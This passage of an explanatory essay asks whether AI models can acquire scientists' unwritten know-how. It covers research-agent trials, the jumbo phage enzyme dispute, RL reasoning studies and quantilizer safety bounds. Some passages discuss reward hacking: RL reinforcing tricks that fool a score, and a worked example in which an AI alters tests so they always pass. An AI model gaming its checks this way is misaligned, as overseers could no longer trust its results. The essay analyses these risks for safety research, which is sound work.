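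The numbers are invented, but they show why the contest can't measure judgement. Another part of the study comes closer to measuring it. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 from the agents' own choice, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents may choose starting points as well as people do, or the starting point may hardly matter after so many attempts.

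The agents' choices were also narrow. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% used the same basic approach, which came from the best-known paper on the subject. The agents were more adventurous when Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel. Their ideas then scored higher for novelty than the human ones and worked at least as well on the main tests, with mixed results in a separate audit.

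Scientists who use AI may be narrowing their choices too. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who studied 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics studied. Bisht and colleagues attribute this to scientists being drawn to problems with plenty of data and an easily measured goal.

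Chen and colleagues' agents worked on that kind of problem, because people had already chosen the tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that much of alignment research consists of fuzzier tasks that are hard to supervise. They worry that agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

### Six days on an open question

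In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents do research without a score to improve. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The agent wrote a paper on each question, and the original authors, who had spent months on the same question, reviewed it as they would a conference submission.

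The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, including a one-day extension. They had graphics processors, web access and $3,000 each for model use. They did all the engineering without help, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers, both of which the authors rejected.

| | Personas paper | Tabular data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How a model's personas are structured and how well people can control them | How to detect that new data differ from the data a model can handle |
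| What the agent did early | Planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5 | Rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours |
| Share of model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Reviewer's score out of 6 | 2 | 1 |

Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own starting ideas, so the models shared the researchers' judgement at that point. But the agents then tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the results looked poor. Because they had tried their most ambitious ideas first, they were left with their weakest ones. The second agent concluded that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

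The agents also used good criticism badly. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither agent started again. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good one.

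Ding and Li (2025), whom Bisht and colleagues cite, placed language models in simulated discovery tasks. The models extended known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis, which Bisht and colleagues see as an effect of training on papers that leave out failures. The 2026 study complicates Ding and Li's result, because its agents gave up their best hypotheses too early, on weak evidence, and then held on to a poor plan despite strong evidence against it. In both studies, the models seem to have misjudged how much a result should count, much as the Glasgow physicists did with sapphire before they watched Checkhov work.

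Missing text is only one possible cause of the agents' failures. The agents also forgot explicit instructions as the days went by, including the paper's length limit. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge time because they learned from human writing but can do in hours what takes a person weeks. One agent declared its work finished hours before the deadline, soon after another rejection. The researchers disagree about whether to call the main failure a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting locked into an idea.

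Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. The researchers repeated the tabular data experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures, although this agent did find realistic data. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since, and their results could differ.

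### Hunches and notes

Timothy Lee, a journalist, argues in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026) that current models can't change the way a person does while spending months on a question. Lee pasted part of his unpublished 2012 essay into ChatGPT and asked who had written it. After nine paragraphs it confidently named him, but it couldn't point to any feature of the text that identified him. This resembles the tacit knowledge Polanyi described.

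Lee argues that the model gained this knowledge during training, from large amounts of his published writing. Developers then freeze its weights. People keep forming new hunches as they work, whereas a model in use can only hold recent material in its working memory or write notes to itself. Lee compares this to an office that hires a different temporary worker every week, each leaving detailed notes for the next. The notes can pass on facts and plans, but whatever a worker has a feel for and can't put into words is lost.

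Kirgis and colleagues mention an experiment that supports him. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, had leading models play a complex board game and write down the lessons they learned. The models had not improved after 30 games. But the agents of Chen and colleagues also started each attempt with only written notes, and their scores rose steadily. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's results, the score fell by about six percentage points, although they tried this only once. Notes seem to work well when the lesson is a method that comes with a score.

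In the comments on Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, one reader said that developers can collect everything an agent has learned and train the next model on it, and doubted that human learning is fundamentally different. Another, who had worked with scientists, said that their job is about 0.1% deep insight and mostly collecting data. A third replied that even repeating an experiment can require flying in someone from the original laboratory to show where they kicked the machine. Lee acknowledged that he had not tested whether he could teach a model to recognise a new author.

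It is uncertain how soon models could be retrained continuously. The LessWrong essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that methods for updating a model's weights while people use it may be closer than most people assume. But Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes catastrophic forgetting, an unsolved problem in which new training erases old knowledge, and reports some evidence that it is worse in larger models. Companies reduce it by mixing old training data with new, or by adding small trainable layers to a frozen model. If continuous retraining works, a scientist's daily conversations with a model would be very valuable training data, which is one reason for a dispute that began in September 2026.

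### Who found the jumbo phage enzymes?

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in jumbo phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists had given AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA, and asked for interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. CRISPR, the basis of a common gene-editing tool, has a similar pattern. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

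Choosing one oddity out of 200,000 enzymes looks like the judgement that Collins and Thorne think models lack. Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years.

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article from *The New York Times*, gives Mestre's account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group has not published its findings, but it has used Claude regularly for three years. He showed Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He says his group identified the repeating pattern more than a year ago and shared with Claude an unpublished analysis of the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents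 later used as evidence. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, though he admits he can't be sure and that coincidences happen. Reporters saw messages and other records that seemed to show Claude was extensively involved in his research.

Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team can't see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. NDTV notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

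The episode is good evidence of shared judgement if Anthropic is right, because agents with little direction picked out what a specialist had thought worth four years of study. If Mestre's suspicion is right, it shows only that a model can repeat what a scientist told it. The explanation could also lie in between, since the patent filing may have put part of the story into print, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field already knew about these systems. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts, so outsiders can't check how much direction the agents had. Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group recognised the pattern would be an informative test.

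### Training on text from before a discovery

In 2019 Tshitoyan and colleagues used that design with a simpler program. They trained it on about 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science, to represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. They then ranked materials by how similar their names' lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Some of the top materials had never appeared near that word in any abstract.

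To test the ranking, they trained 18 versions of the program, each on abstracts published before a different year, and checked which materials were later studied as thermoelectrics. A material in the top 50 was on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen one to be studied within the next five years. One of the best thermoelectrics known, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, would have been among the top five suggestions four years before anyone reported its performance.

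This is direct evidence that old papers contain information about what researchers will pursue next. It doesn't show that the suggestions were the best ones, because the test mainly measured whether scientists later studied a material. The amine experiments showed how strongly habit can guide that choice.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, training a model on text up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be hard to explain away if no later text had slipped into the training data. Failure would mean less, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on, so the model might be too weak.

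Bisht and colleagues describe a case that would suit a smaller version of the test. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the result because it contradicted everything the model had read. Somebody could check by describing the pattern to a model trained only on text from before 1982 and asking it what to do next. But many researchers rejected the pattern for years before Shechtman won a Nobel Prize for it, so a model that dismissed it would have shared their judgement.

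## Can the missing process be added by recording scientists or by trial and error?

Training a model on text from before a discovery measures what the written record already contains. To add what it lacks, developers have paid people to record how they work, and they have let models attempt tasks and reinforced the attempts that succeed. The two methods have been tried on very different scales.

### Paying people to write down their thoughts

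In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, offered to pay writers to put unwritten reasoning into words. Its Visible Thoughts Project asked for text adventures in which a player types actions and a dungeon master, who invents the world, describes what happens. Writers had to record the dungeon master's thoughts at each step as well as the text the player would read. In MIRI's sample, the player hears a shout on the way to breakfast at a magical academy. According to the notes, a student has just found a zombie, the player's friend will recognise the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, and the shout is there to start the plot.

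MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures and a further $1 million for a batch of 100. Each would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts, and would take a skilled author about two months. MIRI planned to retrain a model on the collection to produce thoughts first and then prose that followed from them, and hoped that readers could predict the story from the thoughts or change the story by changing a thought.

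MIRI chose storytelling because language models already wrote good paragraphs, and because an introspective author could probably say why the next paragraph should go a certain way. It wanted thoughts that helped produce the text, and ruled out explanations added afterwards.

MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing. MIRI had hoped to get a new kind of training data and find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither happened. The field had also moved on, and data that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful in 2024. The original announcement dates the closure to 31 May 2024. MIRI's guide for its writers gives 31 May 2023, almost certainly by mistake, because the same page has a notice from October 2023 that stops the recruitment of new writers.

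MIRI's account of the closure mentions no model trained on the adventures, so the project provides little evidence on whether written thoughts help. It does show how much work they take to produce, even for a task that people do entirely in words. The planned collection of 30 million words would have taken one author an estimated 20 years, and it is tiny beside the text used in pretraining.

### Filming the bench

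Transfyr, a start-up that announced $25 million of funding in August 2026, records work done mostly by hand. The New York Times (2026) describes its laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where scientists wear small cameras on headbands and murmur a commentary into microphones instead of keeping notebooks. Three more cameras point down at each work station. Software identifies the equipment and hand movements, and writes a description of every few seconds of video. The company also stores instrument readings, and it records the lot numbers of glove boxes in case fumes from a batch of gloves affect an experiment.

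Recording can catch details that scientists miss in their own work. Charlie Low, a technician whose colleagues at the Broad Institute admired her for getting experiments to work, came to Transfyr's laboratory to extract RNA from cells. One step called for a 90-second reaction, but the recording showed that hers lasted 120 seconds because she started the timer after the reaction had begun. She hadn't noticed, and the longer reaction improved the result.

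In Collins's scheme this is unrecognised knowledge. However carefully Low had written down her method, she would have written 90 seconds, and she would have told an interviewer the same. A recording could also have shown that the Berkeley and Boston laboratories stirred their breast tissue at different speeds. But the story about Low is a single example from a company that sells the equipment, and it is easier to find differences than to identify the ones that matter. Transfyr's co-founder Anna Marie Wagner calls the variation among well-trained scientists "pretty jaw-dropping". If two laboratories differ in 200 details and only one detail affects the result, testing each at the usual 5% threshold will also flag about ten that have no effect. Somebody then has to repeat the experiment, changing one detail at a time, to find the one that matters.

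Brian Nosek, who studies replication at the University of Virginia, told The New York Times that a direct test would be to take 50 laboratories, track half of the experiments and compare progress. Nobody has reported such a trial. Collins was fairly optimistic about the company because molecular biology is a mature field, but he doubted that recordings would reveal much where scientists still disagree about which experiments are worth doing. A laboratory camera can't record the experiments that a scientist considered and rejected before coming in. It also can't record how firmly a hand presses, although a sensor could measure that.

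### Can people report their own reasoning?

The spoken commentary is supposed to supply what the cameras miss, so its value depends on how well scientists understand their own thinking. Jonathan Livny, who runs Low's laboratory, told The New York Times that the best experimenters sometimes don't know why they are good, and forget the 20 approaches that failed.

Psychologists have found the same outside laboratories. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and none of them mentioned position. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

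Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a narrower kind of report in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people who think aloud while solving a problem report fairly accurately what they are attending to, and that doing so slows them down without much changing how they think. Reports become unreliable when people have to explain their thinking or recall it long afterwards.

On this evidence, a commentary spoken during the work is better than a Nobel lecture told from memory, and MIRI was right to reject explanations written afterwards. But no commentary would have included Low's extra 30 seconds, because she wasn't paying attention to them. Capturing both choices and habits therefore takes a spoken commentary and a recording of the work. Even then, the reason a scientist gives for a hunch may not be the real one, as with the people who cited the quality of the knit.

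### Publishing the dead ends

When research is done on a computer, recording the process may take almost no extra effort, because scientists increasingly work by typing instructions to an AI agent. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning these conversations into a new kind of publication, the Agent-Native Research Artifact. This is a package of files containing the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code with every setting, the raw results, and a branching history of what the researchers tried. An entry for a dead end gives the idea, how it failed and the lesson. When a conversation ends, a program goes through it and files the decisions, marking whether the person or the AI proposed each one.

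They first measured how much ordinary papers leave out. Experts had listed 8,921 things a person must know or do to reproduce 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. The group then gave one AI agent a package and another the usual paper, with its code where available, and compared the agents' performance. In the table, the scores for reproduction tasks are weighted by difficulty, and the other scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

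| Test | Paper and code | Package |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions on methods and results | 80.8 | 95.6 |
| 115 questions on details such as settings | 67.8 | 92.6 |
| 35 questions on failed attempts | 15.7 | 81.4 |
| 150 reproduction tasks | 57.4 | 64.4 |

The very large gap on failed attempts means little, since the ordinary materials didn't contain the answers. The reproduction tasks are a better test, but the group built the packages partly from the experts' lists, and the judge marked the work against similar requirements. Some of the seven-point gain may therefore come from the packages containing something close to a marking scheme. A real author might not think to include those details.

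In one test, two agents tried to improve on existing solutions to five programming and machine-learning tasks, but only one had a record of what earlier agents had tried. That agent made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one task it found a good approach after nine minutes, while the other agent spent more than six hours on variants of a worse one. On another, the agent without the record abandoned a method that didn't work, then tried it again five and a half hours later, apparently having forgotten the first attempt.

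The agent with the record did better on three tasks and worse on two. On one of the two it lost, it kept to a design that the record recommended, while the other agent found that it could compress the input, which nobody had recorded trying. When Liu and colleagues repeated the two tasks it had lost with an older and weaker model, the record helped on both. A record of other people's attempts may be most useful to a system that wouldn't have found anything better alone, although five tasks can't establish this. The amine experiments suggest a similar danger, since models trained on chemists' choices predicted failure too often under unfamiliar conditions.

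The failures in this test came from earlier AI agents, so the test doesn't show how useful human dead ends are. The group also excludes physical experiments until someone digitises their records. A package built from a finished paper lacks whatever the paper left out.

Samsonau (2026), in *Visible, Trackable, Forkable*, objects to scientists finishing research in private and then publishing it whole. He wants them to work as open-source programmers do, recording every change and the reason for it, so that anyone can go back to a decision and try the alternative. He points out that shared data and even open notebooks show what scientists did and measured, but not why they changed direction. He argues by analogy and reports no trial, and the weekly record of thoughts he proposes would have the weaknesses of any self-report.

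Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, asks for much less: a short record, kept during the work, of which choices AI influenced. Journals currently make researchers say only whether they used AI. Such a record wouldn't teach a model how to do research, but it might have settled part of the argument over the jumbo phage enzymes, where outsiders can't tell how much direction the agents received.

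### Learning steps from a score

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a finished attempt, but it doesn't need an example of the steps. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program finds that four reach the right answer. Training then adjusts the model's numbers *θ* in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(z_i)$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is a solution, *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, and *r̄* is the average, here 0.25. Each correct solution gets a weight of 0.75, which makes it more probable, and each wrong one gets −0.25. If checking an answer tends to lead to correct solutions, checking becomes more common, although nobody told the model to check. The cost is that training also reinforces any trick that fools the score.

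In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of long reasoning. The model's accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and its solutions grew much longer and began to revisit earlier steps. Some were hard to read because they mixed languages. This is roughly the behaviour MIRI had wanted to buy, although MIRI mainly wanted thoughts that people could understand.

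The method still depends on what the model can already do. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, at least one of 64 attempts will be right 73% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, that falls to less than 1%. When every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied what a model needs before reinforcement learning can improve its reasoning. They gave two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number game in which a player might have to make 43 from 50, 8, 4 and 3 (50 − 8 + 4 − 3). Qwen improved a great deal and Llama hardly at all. Before this training, Qwen already checked results, abandoned approaches that weren't working, set intermediate goals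 and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama briefly on examples that showed them. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits. Checking and backtracking mattered most in this game.

The group also looked for the habits in large collections of mathematical web pages and found them only rarely. When they continued Llama's pretraining on pages with more of this behaviour, the model later improved under reinforcement learning much as Qwen had. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, at least for a number game and small models. The written record contains a little of the process, and adding slightly more is enough for trial and error to work. This approach doesn't require a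 large archive of human thoughts, because another language model wrote the examples.

### How much does the pretrained model already hold?

If a pretrained model can already produce the right reasoning on rare occasions, drawing enough samples should reveal it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, did this with several families of models, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared each pretrained model (the base model) with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p*, the chance of this is

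$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given a large number of attempts. In a hypothetical example, a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving any problem, while the trained model has a 60% chance per attempt on 70% of problems and no chance on the others. With one attempt, the trained model solves 42% of the problems and the base model 2%. After about 60 attempts, both solve about 70%, and after 250 the base model solves 99%.

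Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that this kind of training makes existing reasoning more reliable without adding new reasoning. Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns. If they are right, models already learn more of the process from pretraining on human text than we can see in a single answer, and good examples can teach them reasoning that trial and error can't.

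One objection from other researchers is that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by luck, through a wrong argument. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is sound too, and on that measure the trained models keep their lead at large *k*. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found at least one sound argument for most of the problems they checked, so luck probably explains only part of their result.

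Another objection concerns long chains of steps. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) describes a model that learned some artificial functions for changing text and was then trained by reinforcement learning on combinations of two. Afterwards it could handle longer combinations that it had never practised. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes 30 steps about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it succeeds about one time in five. The successful sequence was always in the base model's distribution, in the sense that its probability was above zero, but finding it by sampling would have taken millions of attempts on average.

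So whether the reasoning was "already there" depends on how many samples researchers draw. A thousand attempts will usually find a solution that has a probability above one in 300 per attempt and miss one that has a probability of one in a million. Researchers also can't tell how much of a commercial base model's ability comes from ordinary human writing, because companies now include text written by other models in pretraining data.

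*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this last problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning helped the models solve problems slightly too hard for them but did little for problems far beyond them. It also did little for a type of problem that was almost absent from pretraining, but when that type made up about 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could build on it. Nobody knows whether the same percentage holds for real science. If a similar one does, the question for bench skill is whether text contains even that small amount.

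### Open problems with cheap answers

Open problems in mathematics test whether this can go beyond what people have already done, since nobody has written down the solutions. Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, then unreleased, including solutions to three of Erdős's problems. The magazine also describes an earlier solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. It says related techniques solved other important problems within days. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told the magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

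These announcements are also selective. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI acknowledged trying other major problems without success, but did not disclose how many, how much people had helped, or what the failures cost. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the ten successes came from 15 problems or 1,000.

Epoch AI, the research group that ran the board-game experiment, designed a test that counts the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, chose from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours (Epoch AI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems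 in the first round, solved two problems, or 3%.

The system solved only two problems, but it had no help, and specialists had left both unsolved. Epoch AI later listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Those solutions appeared too late to be in the training data of any model Epoch had evaluated by late October. The August announcements alone would have suggested a score much higher than 3%. But the comparison isn't exact, because the problems Bloom selected may be harder than those OpenAI chose, and OpenAI may have spent far more than $300 on each of its problems.

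In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, so they need human readers. If each took a specialist two days, a hundred would take most of a working year. Even with a Lean proof, somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

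The verified proofs are strong evidence that a model can find working arguments that no human record contains, but they don't show that human process records were unnecessary. Mathematics has public discussions such as Gowers's project and textbooks full of worked steps, and AI companies also pay specialists to write out solutions. OpenAI has not said what went into these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of their ability came from trial and error and how much from the examples. A proof also doesn't show whether the model found it in a way a mathematician would recognise.

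### Slow answers in the laboratory

Trial and error is harder to apply in the lab than in mathematics, mostly because each attempt takes longer to score. Suppose training uses 6.4 million attempts. If a program checks each one in a second, a thousand computers finish in under two hours. Ginkgo's robots ran about 36,000 reactions in six months, and at that rate 6.4 million would take about 89 years. Those reactions were small and easy to run in parallel. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* describes the usual alternative, in which people spend many hours mixing hundreds of solutions by hand.

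Robots also break down. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a graduate student at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where an AI agent proposes new materials and machines make them. When an alert comes at night, the student looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the fault from bed. An attempt that fails because a gripper dropped a dish gives no information about the chemistry, so someone has to separate such failures from failures of the chemistry before a model is trained on them. Some experiments also leave little room for trial and error. Guo (2026) interviewed 12 hands-on scientists in fields from nuclear fusion to primate cognition, and several said their experiments were too high-stakes to risk a mistake by an AI.

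Human records are therefore most useful where trials are slow. If a model's suggestions work 2% of the time, it takes about 50 experiments on average to get one success. If a good record raises the rate to 20%, it takes about five. That saves only a few seconds when a program is checking proofs, but when each experiment takes a week, it shortens the work from about a year to five weeks. Published negative results also help by reducing the number of trials needed.

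These fields also have the fewest records and are the most expensive to record. A few recordings may be enough to help if Gandhi and colleagues' result carries over from a number game, but no one seems to have tested that. Their examples could teach Llama to check its work even when they were wrong, because checking is a habit that applies to any sum. A film of Low's RNA extraction contains one useful fact, that 120 seconds works better than 90, and perhaps some habits that would help with other experiments. Testing this would require training a general model on such films and then trying it on procedures it had never seen.

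## How does the gap affect systems kept close to human behaviour?

Because reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit flaws in its score, some safety researchers prefer to keep a system close to what people already do. Their proposals, such as the quantilizer, start from the human prior and so inherit its gaps. A short calculation shows how much these gaps limit the quantilizer.

### The quantilizer and its bound

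Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. Her design needs a score *U(a)* for every action *a* and a trusted distribution γ over the actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that γ could weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under γ add up to *q*. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to γ. With *q* = 1, it imitates people. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it comes to pick the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under γ.

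Suppose a system has to make a computer program pass its tests, and the trusted distribution contains four actions.

| Action | Probability under γ | Score | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the code and change little | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Fix the obvious bug | 40% | 6 | 0 |
| Rewrite the faulty part | 9.9% | 8 | 0 |
| Alter the tests so that they always pass | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

A system that maximises the score always alters the tests, which causes a harm of 100. Imitating people gives an average score of 4.2 and an average harm of 0.1. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% keeps only the last two actions. It rewrites the faulty part 99% of the time and alters the tests 1% of the time, so its average score is 8.02 and its average harm is 1. That is 1/*q*, or ten, times the harm of imitation.

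The harm can never be worse than this ratio. Write *c(a)* for the harm of an action, which nobody needs to know in advance but which must not be negative. Keeping only the best fraction *q* and rescaling makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's probabilities satisfy *Q(a)* ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by the harm and adding up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]}{q}$$

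The argument doesn't use the score, so the bound holds however badly the score is chosen. The bound does require that harm is never negative. If an action outside the best fraction had a large hidden benefit, the quantilizer would lose that benefit, and the bound could fail.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why. Suppose we know only that the average harm under γ is *k*. If a system makes some action *t* times as likely as γ does, all the harm might come from that action, and the system's expected harm would then be *tk*. To guarantee at most *k*/*q*, the system must therefore keep every action to at most 1/*q* times its probability under γ. A quantilizer gets the highest score within that limit by raising the best actions to the limit until the probabilities add up to 1.

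### A discovery that takes ten steps

The rarer successes are in the trusted distribution, the smaller *q* has to be. Suppose the trusted distribution is a researcher's attempts at a discovery that takes ten steps. She gets each step right half the time, so one attempt in 1,024 gets all ten right. A quantilizer that imitates her and is meant to succeed nearly every time needs a *q* of about 1/1,024. If a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and one of her attempts has an expected harm of one in a million, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand.

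Suppose a model trained on text lacks some of the researcher's know-how and gets each of the ten steps right only a quarter of the time. About one attempt in a million succeeds (4<sup>10</sup> is 1,048,576). With *q* that small, the bound on expected harm is slightly more than 1, which guarantees nothing because the probability of a disaster can't exceed 1.

| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts per success | Bound on expected harm |
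|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| 40% | 9,537 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 169,351 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 1,048,576 | None |

A model's know-how is also uneven, as the tests of bench skill suggested. If the model matches the researcher on nine steps but gets the tenth right one time in 100, perhaps because it depends on something like greasing a thread, it needs 51,200 attempts per success. That one missing skill makes the bound about 0.05, 50 times worse than the researcher's.

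These figures describe the worst case, in which every disaster is among the attempts with the best scores. If harmful attempts score no better than others, the quantilizer's expected harm stays at one in a million. Nobody can rely on that, though, because attempts that exploit a flaw in the scoring tend to score well, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

Choosing a larger *q* lowers both the harm and the chance of success. If one attempt in 1,024 succeeds and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer succeeds about 10% of the time and its expected harm is at most one in 10,000. The ratio of harm to success is still about one in a thousand. If a single trusted attempt has expected harm *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, then for any *q* of at least *p*, the bound on harm per success is *k*/*p*. This is also the expected harm of repeating trusted attempts until one succeeds. Missing know-how lowers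 *p* and so raises this bound, and no choice of *q* can offset that.

The quantilizer can still save a lot of work because it carries out only the attempt it selects. But it needs a score for attempts that nobody has carried out. A computer can check a proof without physical risk, but the score of an untried laboratory procedure is only a prediction.

### Checking each step before the next

The number of attempts grows so quickly because the quantilizer has to find ten right steps at once. If somebody can check each step before the next one begins, it only has to find one right step at a time, and a *q* of one quarter is enough for the weaker model. Suppose that the expected harm of a step drawn from the trusted distribution is at most one in ten million, whatever came before. Quantilizing raises this to at most four in ten million, and over ten steps

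$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{10}c_t\Big]\;\le\;10\times 4\times 10^{-7}=4\times 10^{-6}$$

The total is at most four in a million, because the factors of four now add up instead of multiplying. The researcher's know-how also matters much less. A quantilizer that imitates her would have a bound of two in a million, so being half as good at every step only doubles the bound here, whereas it would multiply the bound by 1,024 with one check at the end.

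Checking less often brings the problem back. The table gives the bound in disasters per million projects, with the same assumption about harm.

| Steps between checks | Right half the time | Right a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | No guarantee |

So the argument needs steps that somebody can check, but many steps in research, such as hanging the sapphire in Glasgow, cannot be checked quickly. The choice of the next experiment is even harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether it was good until the project ends.

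The know-how gap also matters again when the check is unreliable. Suppose a checker passes every right step and 5% of the wrong ones. If a model gets a quarter of its steps right unaided, about 87% of the steps that pass are right. If it gets half right, about 95% are. All ten steps are then right about 25% of the time for the weaker model and 61% for the stronger one.

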